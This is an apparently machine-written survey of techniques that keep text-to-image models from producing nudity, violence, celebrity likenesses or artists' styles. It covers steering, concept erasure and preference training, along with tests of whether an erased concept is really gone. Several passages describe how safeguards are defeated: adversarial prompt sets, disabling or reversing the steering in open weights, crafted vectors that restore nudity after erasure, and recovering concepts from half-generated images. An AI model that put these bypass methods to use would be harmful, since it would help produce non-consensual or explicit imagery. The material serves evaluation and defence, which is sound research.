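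This second attempt used classifier guidance, which needs no safety text. At each step, the software calculates which small change to the picture would raise the classifier's score fastest, then changes the picture in the opposite direction. A picture that passes the first check stays unchanged, and the user waits for a second generation only when the first one fails.

On a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy images, the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report the earlier rate or the number of prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The launch version also had other safeguards, so steering may account for only part of the improvement.

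### Methods for newer models

Disguised prompts can get past Safe Latent Diffusion. If a disguised prompt leads to exactly the same prediction as the safety text, μ is zero and the method applies no correction. In *SAFREE*, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts meant to produce nudity. Even the maximum setting lowered the attacks' success rate only from 96% to 84%.

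SAFREE edits the prompt's vectors. It leaves out each word in turn and measures how far the rest of the prompt lies from a set of unsafe terms. If leaving out a word moves the prompt clearly away from those terms, SAFREE removes the part of that word's vector that points toward them. This lowered the success rate of the MMA-Diffusion attack to 59%. On the I2P prompts, it cut the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 3.4%, compared with 11.5% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting.

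*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) addresses two difficulties with newer generators. The language models that now encode prompts spread a concept's meaning across the whole sentence, so editing single words removes less of it. Some generators also need only four or eight steps, which leaves little time for small corrections to add up.

Their method, VESFlow, uses a classifier and works on flow-matching models. A classifier trained on finished pictures can't judge a noisy one, so the software first estimates the final image by following the model's predicted velocity to the end. It then adds a correction to the velocity:

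correction = strength × t / (1 − t) × (gradient of g) / (1 − g)

Here g is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the final image will be unsafe, and its gradient is the direction in which that estimate rises fastest. Time t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. Since generation runs against the velocity, adding this term moves the image away from unsafe content. For a given gradient, the correction is nine times as strong at g = 0.9 as at g = 0.1. The time factor is 9 at t = 0.9 and about 0.1 at t = 0.1, so most of the steering happens early. The factor would be infinite at t = 1, so the software caps it.

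This is nearly the reverse of the warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion, but a generator with only a few steps needs the correction from the first one. When Choi and Yoon skipped it at the first of eight steps, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell, another set of adversarial prompts, rose from 27% to 58%.

The table gives success rates for prompts seeking nudity. The last column gives CLIP scores for how well images match harmless prompts, where higher is better.

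| Method | Generator | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Match to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | SDXL | 53% → 24% | 50% → 17% | 27.8 → 27.8 |
| SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 3 | 65% → 43% | 53% → 17% | 31.8 → 31.6 |
| VESFlow | FLUX, 8 steps | 65% → 27% | 67% → 5% | 26.0 → 26.0 |
| VESFlow | MeanFlow, 4 steps | 71% → 15% | 42% → 8% | 25.7 → 25.7 |

VESFlow kept its quality scores partly because it first compares the prompt with a list of unsafe words and skips the steering if the two are far apart. Without this check, quality still changed little at moderate steering strengths, but each image took more than twice as long. The check could bring back the problem that I2P exposed, since VESFlow may skip the steering for a harmless-looking prompt that still produces a nude picture. Choi and Yoon don't report a test on I2P.

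Another recent method adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt during generation, using a classifier's score for the estimated final image. Na, Kang and colleagues tested it on FLUX in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), using prompts meant to produce violence. Without steering, 11% of the images were safe. Steering at three increasing strengths raised this to 28%, 53% and 70%, while similarity to the unsteered image (1 means identical) fell to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. Some of that change is intended, but a developer who wants a higher share of safe images has to accept more of it.

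These results don't show which method is best, because each group found that its own method outperformed its rivals. Yoon and colleagues found that SAFREE stopped 89% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, while Safe Latent Diffusion stopped at most 43%. When Na and colleagues tested nudity prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion stopped 76% and SAFREE only 36%. Choi and Yoon then found that Na and colleagues' method had almost no effect on nudity in eight-step FLUX. Differences in settings, judges and numbers of steps may explain much of the disagreement, and a developer would need to run its own comparison.

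### Limits of steering

Safe Latent Diffusion relies on what the generator has learned about the content it should avoid. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing every inappropriate image from the training data, since a model that has never learned what a weapon looks like can't be steered away from one. This advice conflicts with the case for strict filtering, although their test on Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that a model trained on partly filtered data has still learned enough for the method to work.

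Classifier-based methods work only against the concepts their classifier was trained to recognize. A nudity classifier does nothing against violence, so Choi and Yoon had to train a second classifier for violence. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) avoids training a classifier for each concept by using general models that can compare a picture with a written list of unwanted concepts.

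Steering can also change harmless pictures. Safe Latent Diffusion compares predictions one number at a time, and even a harmless landscape is likely to have some numbers below the threshold. The side effects are easier to see with a narrow target. When Yoon and colleagues used SAFREE to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it in 35% of the images requested in that style, down from 95%. But GPT-4o's accuracy in recognising other artists' styles also fell, from 95% to 85%, and images in those styles differed more from the originals than they did under Safe Latent Diffusion.

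A particular person's face is even harder to steer away from. Nudity has visible features that many pictures share, the model was trained on plenty of alternatives to it, and the software can add clothes while keeping the rest of the scene. Faces differ from one another only in small details, so a push strong enough to remove one person may alter other people too. A safety text would also need a name that the model learned in training, which rules out most private people, and a classifier would need pictures of everyone it protects. None of these studies tested steering on a named person. OpenAI steered DALL·E 3 away from racy images, but for public figures it relied on refusals, blocklists and an output filter.

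Users of an open-weight model may be able to turn off steering without deleting its code. According to Hugging Face, setting the safety scale below 1 disables steering in the public version of Safe Latent Diffusion, and users can also rewrite the safety text. Schramowski and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the steering direction to make the model produce mainly inappropriate images.

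## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the code that steers its output. Concept erasure puts the restriction in the weights instead, and it takes much less computation than filtering the data and retraining. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images at 150,000 GPU-hours. Most of the edits researchers have tried on Stable Diffusion 1.4 take between a second and about an hour.

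### Training the model to turn away

The method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), builds something like a negative prompt into the weights. It needs only the name of the unwanted concept and two copies of the model. One copy never changes. For each half-finished picture, this copy predicts the noise twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once without text. Training then adjusts the other copy until its own prediction for the concept's name matches

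target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

The difference in brackets is the concept's direction, and η sets how far the edited model should move in the opposite direction. The edited model generates the half-finished pictures itself during training, so nobody has to collect images of the concept.

In the earlier negative-prompt example, the network predicted (0.2, 0.1) without text and (0.3, 0.5) for "glasses". With η = 1, the target for "glasses" is (0.2, 0.1) − (0.1, 0.4) = (0.1, −0.3). Ordinary guidance, which usually strengthens a prompt, then pushes the picture further away from it. If the prediction without text stays the same, a guidance scale of 5 gives (0.2, 0.1) + 5 × (−0.1, −0.4) = (−0.3, −1.9).

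Gandikota and colleagues change different weights for different concepts. The cross-attention layers respond to the words of the prompt, so changing only these layers removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and mostly preserves other painters' styles. The other layers contribute to an object's appearance whether or not the prompt mentions it. Changing them is suited to removing nudity, which often appears unrequested, but when the researchers used this method to remove Van Gogh's style, many other artists' styles changed too.

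On the I2P prompts, ESD cut the number of exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector found in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images from 796 to 134. The count for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, was 417. A larger η removed more nudity but also made the model worse at generating unrelated objects. With η = 1, ESD removed 83% of the nudity, and a classifier's accuracy in recognising ten unrelated kinds of object fell by 7%. With η = 10, ESD removed 92% of the nudity, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 34%.

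In a test of style removal, 13 people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made a sixth picture. Genuine works averaged 3.85, works by similar artists 3.16 and imitations by the unedited model 3.21. Imitations averaged 1.12 after ESD, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 with a negative prompt. The test covered only five artists or series, but it used human judgement, whereas most later studies of style used automatic scores.

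### Replacing the concept with something else

ESD trains the model to avoid a concept without specifying what to draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concept Ablation, which trains the model to draw a substitute chosen by the developer. This substitute, called the anchor, is usually a broader category, such as a robot for the film robot R2D2, a dog for the cartoon dog Snoopy or a painting for a Van Gogh.

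To erase Grumpy Cat, a real cat famous for its frown, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 images from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. Training reduces the gap

‖prediction for "a cute little cat" − prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat"‖

on the same noisy image, treating the first prediction as fixed. Because the name "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training also includes ordinary cat prompts to stop the model's idea of a cat from drifting. The whole process takes about five minutes per concept.

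Giving the model a substitute for the unwanted concept turned out to matter. Kumari and colleagues first tried without one, only increasing the model's error on images of the concept. With longer training, this produced noise, and it damaged related concepts, such as the robot BB8 when the target was R2D2.

The same method can remove a memorised photograph. For eight images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised, an average of 60.1% of the pictures generated from the original caption counted as copies at an SSCD cut-off of 0.5. The method reduced that average to 0.3%. Finding an anchor was harder because many paraphrases of a caption also produced the memorised image. The researchers generated several paraphrases, added the three that most often produced copies to the prompts they wanted to change, and used the ten that produced the fewest copies as anchors. The method is useful for a model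 that is already trained, but the developer must know which images the model has memorised.

Erasing a name doesn't necessarily erase everything associated with it. After researchers removed Van Gogh from a model, it could still generate *The Starry Night* when a prompt gave the title, so they had to erase the title separately.

### Editing weights with a formula

ESD and Concept Ablation both train the model gradually. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new weights directly, which takes less than a minute. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the matrices that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. For each such matrix, W_old, it looks for a new matrix W that minimises

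Σ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. It asks the new matrix to treat each unwanted concept cᵢ as the old matrix treated its replacement cᵢ*, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for "nudity". The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve, cⱼ, whose results should stay as they were. The solution is

W = (Σ W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

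where c cᵀ is the square matrix obtained by multiplying the vector c, written as a column, by the same vector written as a row.

Suppose each caption is a vector of two numbers and the old matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The unwanted concept is (1, 0), its replacement is (0, 1), and the developer also wants to preserve (0, 1). The second bracket of the solution is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the first gives

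W = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and keeps (0, 1) where it was, so it meets both requirements exactly. But the formula didn't include a related caption at (0.8, 0.6). The old matrix left this caption unchanged, while the new one moves it to (0, 1.4). Its first number, which distinguished it from the replacement, is now 0, and the vector is 40% longer. This is why erasing one painter can alter others whose captions have similar vectors.

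The developer could add the related caption to the list of concepts to preserve. The formula then gives

W = [[0.32, 0.24], [0.68, 0.76]]

which moves the related caption only to (0.4, 1.0). However, the unwanted concept now goes to (0.32, 0.68) instead of (0, 1), so about a third of it survives. Three requirements are too many for a matrix with two columns to meet exactly.

The vectors for real captions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 each contain 768 numbers, so UCE can meet far more requirements than in the two-number example, though still a limited number. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase some of 1,000 artists and tried to preserve the rest. With 100 erased, Stable Diffusion's images still matched ordinary captions nearly as well as before (a CLIP score of 30.1, down from 31.3). With 500 erased, the score fell to 21.1 and the images became much worse. The researchers suggest that the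 model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Judging from the two-number example, another reason may be that 1,000 requirements can't all hold exactly in 768 dimensions, and the errors grow as more of the requirements involve a change.

The compromise in the second example also leaves a way back. The vector (9.5, −8.5) is unlike any ordinary caption, but the edited matrix turns it into exactly (1, 0), the result that the unwanted concept used to give. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found such vectors for nudity in a model edited with UCE, and with them the model produced nude images again. Their method, RECE, calculates the vector c′ that minimises

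Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

where c is the original vector for "nudity" and the sum runs over all the edited matrices. The second term keeps c′ short, because erasing a long vector would disturb other concepts more. RECE then erases c′ with the UCE formula and looks for the next such vector. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the vectors stopped producing nudity after three rounds, so Gong and colleagues stopped there to avoid needless damage. RECE took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE, 1,400 for Concept Ablation and 3,720 for ESD.

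Gong and colleagues also noticed that what an edit erases depends on what the model associates with the targeted word. They generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity" with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted 89 female body parts and one male. Erasing "nudity" therefore works better on women's bodies than on men's. On I2P, RECE reduced the number of female body parts from 204 to 8, but male ones only from 56 to 10.

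### From one hundred celebrities to thousands of concepts

To honour removal requests from artists and celebrities, a company would have to erase many concepts at once. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this and tests it on 100 celebrities.

MACE (mass concept erasure) first changes what the words around a concept's name contribute, because a text encoder mixes information from the whole prompt into every vector. Lu and colleagues still generated a puppy after replacing the vector for "puppy" with the one for the marker that ends the text. Kim and No later retrieved memorised pictures from that marker in a similar way. MACE changes the surrounding words' contribution with a formula like UCE's. To erase "airplane", for instance, it makes the neighbouring words behave as they would in a prompt about the sky.

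Next, it trains a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA, for each celebrity. The software generates eight pictures of the person, marks the region containing the person, and trains the add-on to reduce the attention from that region to the name. Training concentrates on the later generation steps. In the early steps, a portrait is a vague outline that could still become anyone, so training on those steps to remove Bill Clinton might also remove everyone else called Bill. Finally, a formula combines the 100 add-ons into one set of weights.

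For the test, the researchers chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognisably, erased 100 and kept 100. A face-recognition program, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, then tried to identify them all. To combine the two results, the researchers used the harmonic mean

score = 2 / (1 / (1 − E) + 1 / R)

where E is the share of pictures of erased celebrities that the program still identified and R is the same share for the retained ones. A model that produces only noise has E = 0 but also R = 0, which makes the score zero. Before the edit, E was 96.5% and R was 93.9%. After it, E was 4.3% and R was 84.6%, for a score of 89.8%. The way of combining the add-ons was important. With a plain weighted average, and without the focus on later steps, E was below 0.1% but R fell to 32%.

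*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own lists of celebrities. The table shows how often the recognition program still identified each group.

| Method | 10 erased: erased group | 10 erased: retained group | 100 erased: erased group | 100 erased: retained group | Seconds to erase 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
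| Unedited model | 94.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| Concept Ablation | 25.5% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 5,400 |
| ESD | 9.8% | 34.9% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 1,800 |
| UCE | 2.5% | 90.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2.1 |
| RECE | 0.3% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 25 |
| MACE | 1.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% | 91.6% | 1,800 |
| OCE | 0.6% | 96.9% | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4.3 |

Sun and colleagues propose OCE, which multiplies the old matrix by a rotation. A rotation changes the directions of vectors but keeps their lengths and the angles between them. In the two-number example, a rotation could not have stretched the related caption or collapsed everything onto one line, but it also could not have met both requirements exactly.

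Most of the older methods that succeeded with ten celebrities failed with 100, either leaving the targets recognisable or ruining pictures of everyone else. The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. Sun and colleagues found that after UCE was used to erase 50 celebrities, 38.9% of the erased group's pictures and 88.3% of the retained group's were still identifiable. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested UCE with 50 celebrities on the same base model, but reported 0.1% and 1.4%. UCE therefore appeared to erase too little in the first test and to destroy the model in the second. The choice of concepts to preserve may explain much of the difference.

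Seo and colleagues went further and erased 2,072 celebrities, styles and characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. Their method, ETC, collects thousands of vectors per concept, rather than one, by placing the name in many different sentences. It fits a probability distribution to these vectors and maps it to a blend of three other concepts, so that a picture of one actor becomes a picture of no particular person. Vectors from the low-probability regions of the distribution serve as examples of what to leave unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to choose related concepts by hand. An added network module learns to make these changes. Because a user could remove the module, the researchers also damaged a layer of the original model so that it produces poor pictures without the module.

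No automatic test reliably detects styles and characters, so 203 people judged whether each concept was still present. A second study, with 153 people, covered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

| Base model | Kind of concept | Number erased | Erased concepts still present | Retained concepts still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Celebrities | 949 | 9.9% | 68.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Styles | 693 | 13.0% | 71.9% |
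| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Characters | 430 | 13.0% | 71.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Celebrities | 250 | 23.1% | 72.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Styles | 151 | 28.1% | 74.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Characters | 114 | 11.7% | 69.3% |

(For styles on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the combined score in the paper doesn't fit the two percentages, so at least one of the three numbers is probably wrong.)

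MACE did much worse at this scale. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, people still recognized 39.6% of the celebrities it had erased and only 46.8% of those it was supposed to keep. But ETC also lost about a fifth of the celebrities it was supposed to keep, compared with SAFREE, the prompt-editing method. SAFREE hardly changed the pictures in this test, and people recognized the right retained celebrity in 90% of them. Seo and colleagues describe their work as the first to erase more than 2,000 concepts from several domains effectively. Kim and Qi mention EMCID, a 2024 method that could make more than 1,000 edits at once.

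### Newer generators

Most erasure methods rely on the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. UCE, RECE and MACE edit cross-attention matrices, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers. Seo and colleagues therefore left UCE and MACE out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and compared ETC with only SAFREE and SPEED. SAFREE left 95% of the erased celebrities recognisable. SPEED, a formula-based method, had done well on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the tests by Sun and colleagues, but in this test it left 42.5% recognisable, and people found the image quality acceptable in only 19% of cases.

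Formula-based editing can still work on such models if the developer finds other matrices to edit. On FLUX.1 dev, Sun and colleagues edited layers that process the text vectors, an approach they took from UCE's public code. In their example pictures, the edited model no longer draws Mickey Mouse, Elon Musk or nudity, or imitates Van Gogh, but it still draws Pikachu and Snoopy and imitates Monet and Picasso. These pictures show that the method can transfer, but they are too few and selectively chosen to establish how often it succeeds.

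Some concept-removal methods don't carry over to autoregressive generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that UCE applies to any model with suitable cross-attention matrices, whether or not it works by removing noise. MACE does not apply to autoregressive models because it needs a denoising schedule to train its add-ons. The published versions of ESD and Concept Ablation also depend on noise predictions.

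### Training for safety in general

Erasing listed concepts works better for a named artist than for violence or humiliation, which can take too many forms to list. Other methods use many prompts to train the model to favour safe images over unsafe ones.

AlignGuard, first released as SafetyDPO, uses direct preference optimisation. Its training data pair a safe image with an unsafe one. Training pushes the model to reduce its prediction error, relative to a frozen copy of the original, by more on the safe image than on the unsafe one. Each pair already identifies the preferred image, so the method needs no separate program to score images. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset contains more than 30,000 prompts on subjects such as harassment, nudity and shocking scenes.

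The results for AlignGuard are hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues list 425 nudity detections on I2P for a version based on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The unedited model had 485 in tests by Gong and colleagues and 586 in tests by Lu and colleagues, so the improvement looks modest. Kumar and colleagues also report that 19.8% of AlignGuard's I2P images were inappropriate overall, but this is lower than all five category rates printed beside it, which range from 20.7% to 33.3%.

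Kumar and colleagues object that a fixed set of pairs doesn't reflect how the model's output changes during training. In their method, SafeDiffusion-R1, the model generates several new images for each prompt, and each image receives a reward. Training makes images with above-average rewards for that prompt more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. It divides the difference between each image's reward and the average by the spread of rewards for the prompt, so that prompts with widely varying rewards don't have an outsized effect.

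The difficulty is that an ordinary reward measures how well an image matches its prompt, and for an explicit prompt the best match is an explicit image. The researchers solve this by changing the text with which the software compares the image. They encode a set of safe descriptions and a set of unsafe ones with a CLIP-style model. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction v that points towards safety. If a prompt's vector z points away from v, the reward uses a new vector in its place:

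z′ = (z + α·v) / ‖z + α·v‖

The reward is the similarity between the image's vector and z′. For example, if v = (0, 1), α = 0.5 (the value in the paper) and an explicit prompt is at (0.8, −0.6), adding half of v gives (0.8, −0.1), which scales to z′ ≈ (0.99, −0.12). An explicit image at (0.8, −0.6) has a similarity of 1 with the original prompt, but its reward is 0.87. A clothed version of the scene at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 with the original prompt, and its reward is 0.99. The model therefore gets a higher reward for drawing the clothed version.

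The training prompts were about 1,900 requests for nudity, written with the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless ones about counting, colours and the positions of objects. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced nudity detections on I2P from 646 to 31. The share of images that the Q16 classifier marked as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, with large drops for violence and self-harm even though the unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity. The tests used different classifiers from the reward, so these improvements weren't simply the result of the model exploiting errors in the reward classifier.

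The paper's abstract reports a lower figure of 15 detections, from a variant that used only unsafe descriptions. That variant produced inappropriate images 33.4% of the time, so no single model achieved both headline results.

Results for ordinary pictures were mixed. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right places, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. Part of this gain came from training on similar prompts, since training on the nudity prompts alone gave 44.1%. But the FID score on everyday captions worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, while UCE left it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues attribute the worsening mainly to training on generated images. They also tried a simpler reward that only penalised images for matching unsafe prompts. The model learned to avoid those images, but its other pictures became much worse, as also happened when Kumari and colleagues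 increased the error on an unwanted concept.

### Comparing nudity, styles, characters and celebrities

Nudity is the only concept on which researchers have tested nearly all these methods in much the same way, by running the I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counting the body parts that NudeNet detects. The usual totals are misleading because they include feet, bellies and armpits, which make up more than half of the detections for the unedited model. The last column of the table leaves these out.

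| Method | Counted by | Detections before | Detections after | After, without feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Gong and colleagues | 646 | 186 | 75 |
| ESD, outside cross-attention | Gong and colleagues | 646 | 121 | 33 |
| Concept Ablation, all weights | Gong and colleagues | 646 | 95 | 30 |
| RECE | Gong and colleagues | 646 | 66 | 18 |
| MACE | Lu and colleagues | 743 | 111 | 36 |
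| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Kumar and colleagues | 646 | 31 | 4 |

Without these parts, the unedited model's count was 304 in the tests with 646 detections and 362 in the one with 743, so every method removed at least three quarters of the more serious detections. RECE and MACE did so by editing only cross-attention, so removing nudity doesn't require changing the other layers, although the experience with ESD had suggested that it did. Settings can matter more than the choice of method. Lu and colleagues counted 838 detections for Concept Ablation, more than for the unedited model, while Gong and colleagues, who let training change all the weights of the denoising network, counted 95.

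Celebrity removal is the next easiest to measure, because a program can recognise celebrities' faces. The best methods now remove 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping most others recognisable. Developers can also redirect a celebrity's name, whereas a harmless-looking prompt that produces nudity gives them no specific term to redirect. Redirecting the name doesn't help when a user supplies a photograph instead.

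It is harder to judge whether a style has been removed. In the ESD study, people had trouble telling an artist's work from similar artists' work, and rated the genuine works not much higher. Automatic scores can mislead because a badly degraded image doesn't resemble any artist's style either. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE reduced CLIP similarity to the erased artists' names from 29.6 to 21.3, while MACE reduced it to 22.6. But UCE also badly degraded the model's ordinary images, so its lower score doesn't show that it erased the styles better.

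Evidence is thinnest for cartoon and film characters. Kumari and colleagues tested three and Grumpy Cat, while Seo and colleagues tested hundreds but relied on one user study for each base model. The prompts in these tests named the character. An edit that redirects only the name may not block the characters that He and colleagues generated from descriptions.

### Use in products

There is little public evidence that any developer uses concept erasure in a product, though there are signs of commercial interest. Adobe partly funded the Concept Ablation paper, which its researchers co-wrote, and a researcher at the Chinese technology company Ant Group helped develop OCE. Lu and colleagues present MACE as a tool that companies could adopt before releasing a model.

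The nearest documented case to concept erasure is the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI trained to answer forbidden requests with harmless pictures. This training changes the weights, but it is more like AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 than like deleting a named concept. OpenAI also keeps its weights private and can block a celebrity's name with a filter, which is easier to update than erasure and doesn't change how the model draws other people's faces. Developers who publish their weights have more to gain from erasure, if the concept stays erased after other people modify the model.

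## Testing whether a removed concept is gone

A model that no longer draws a concept when a prompt names it may still draw it in other circumstances. Carter (2025), in *ACE*, uses cars to illustrate two requirements, generality and specificity. After a developer erases "car", the model should also not draw a car for "a red automobile" (generality), but it should still draw a truck for "a red truck" (specificity). A full test also has to cover prompts that describe a car without any word for it, the quality of unrelated pictures, and whether the edit survives later changes to the model.

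### How the measures can mislead

Most studies measure removal with an automatic detector, such as NudeNet for nudity. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared NudeNet with a stricter test that counted only recognisable explicit anatomy. In one set of 118 cases from their own edited model, NudeNet flagged 36 and the stricter test flagged none. NudeNet's false alarms included armour, puppets, male torsos and blurred patches. The model did worse than a rival, STEREO, by NudeNet's count (31% against 25%), but both scored zero on the stricter test.

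The stricter test instead misses some nude pictures. Xiang and colleagues tuned it on 83 labelled pictures, and even on those it missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. So when the test finds no nude pictures, there may still be a few.

Celebrity detectors have similar problems. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that some erasure methods succeeded partly because they produced pictures with no face. The GIPHY detector has also made the opposite error, identifying Taylor Swift in eight pictures in which Xiang and colleagues saw no resemblance to her.

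CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches a text, can contradict a classifier. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used both to test seven edited models. One method, gradient ascent, raises the model's error on the unwanted concept. Its pictures had the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept, which suggests the worst removal, but a classifier found the concept in only 0.6% of them, the second-lowest share. A general resemblance probably raises the CLIP score, so a picture that shows something related instead of the concept can still score highly.

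Researchers mostly measure overall image quality with FID, which compares image statistics. Lower scores are better. The score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.0 when Xiang and colleagues tested it with 30,000 images, but 17.0 in *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025), which used 5,000. An edited model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the unedited model's score from the same test. FID can also improve while a model gets worse at following prompts. After MACE erased Van Gogh's style, FID improved from 14.0 to 12.4, but the CLIP match to ordinary captions fell from 26.6 to 23.5.

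### Deleted or only blocked

An edit can delete the network's ability to draw a concept, or it can leave that ability intact and stop the usual words from triggering it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three artists' styles.

In one test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps that generate a picture, and the edited model ran the rest. This tests whether the edited network can still complete the concept once a picture of it has begun to form. It isn't a practical way around an edit, because anyone who has the original model could use that instead. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts generated by the same edited model.

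| Method | Concept named in the prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

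All six methods succeeded when tested only with the concept's name as the prompt. But the UCE, RECE and ESD models readily completed the concept when given an image that the original model had half-generated, so these methods mostly block the path from prompt to concept rather than remove the concept. The half-generated image doesn't guarantee this result, because the model edited by gradient ascent almost never completed the concept. The three methods that left the fewest traces of the concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

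No single test was enough to classify a method. The Task Vector model did well in the table, but when the researchers removed part of *The Starry Night* and had the model fill the gap, it generated recognisable pieces of the original. The classifier was little help in this test because it assessed the whole picture, including the untouched part, and so recognised the concept 62% to 69% of the time regardless of the editing method.

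The images a model produces in place of an erased concept can also help show whether the concept is gone. After gradient ascent or Task Vector, the model tended to produce one closely related replacement, as if the prompt still steered it toward the concept but it could only generate something similar. After ESD, the replacements varied much more. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues caution that replacements can sometimes be consistent even when the model retains the concept and prompts just no longer lead to it.

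People trying to recover erased concepts have often succeeded, as one would expect if most edits only block the route.

### Damage to neighbours, and the difficulty of narrow targets

Removing a concept more forcefully can damage the model's handling of unrelated prompts. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) show this in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* with edits to the first layer of the text encoder. On 931 of the I2P prompts, an existing method reduced the rate of unwanted images from 24.8% to 7.1%, while the CLIP match between images and everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A more forceful version cut the rate to 0.75%, but the match fell to 0.187. The researchers explain that early layers hold basic features that many concepts share.

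Lee and colleagues measured such damage more systematically with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object in each of 60 painting styles. After erasing one style, a researcher can check whether the model still draws all the objects and the other 59 styles.

It isn't always clear which related concepts should survive when one is removed. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's. A developer answering a complaint from one living painter would presumably want to keep the styles of similar painters, but current methods don't offer that much control.

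Characters and celebrities are hard to erase because other concepts are so similar to them. Nguyen and colleagues compared methods on three narrow categories of object (a dog breed, garbage trucks and golf balls), three celebrities, Van Gogh's style, and three characters (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2). The table gives the share of pictures that still showed the concept in the harder of their two recovery tests.

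| Method | Narrow object categories | Celebrities | Van Gogh | Characters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 84% | 91% | 86% | 97% | 17.0 |
| DUO | 65% | 73% | 74% | 92% | 17.1–18.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 76% | 77% | 83% | 95% | 17.5–18.5 |
| STEREO | 5% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 26.3–28.0 |
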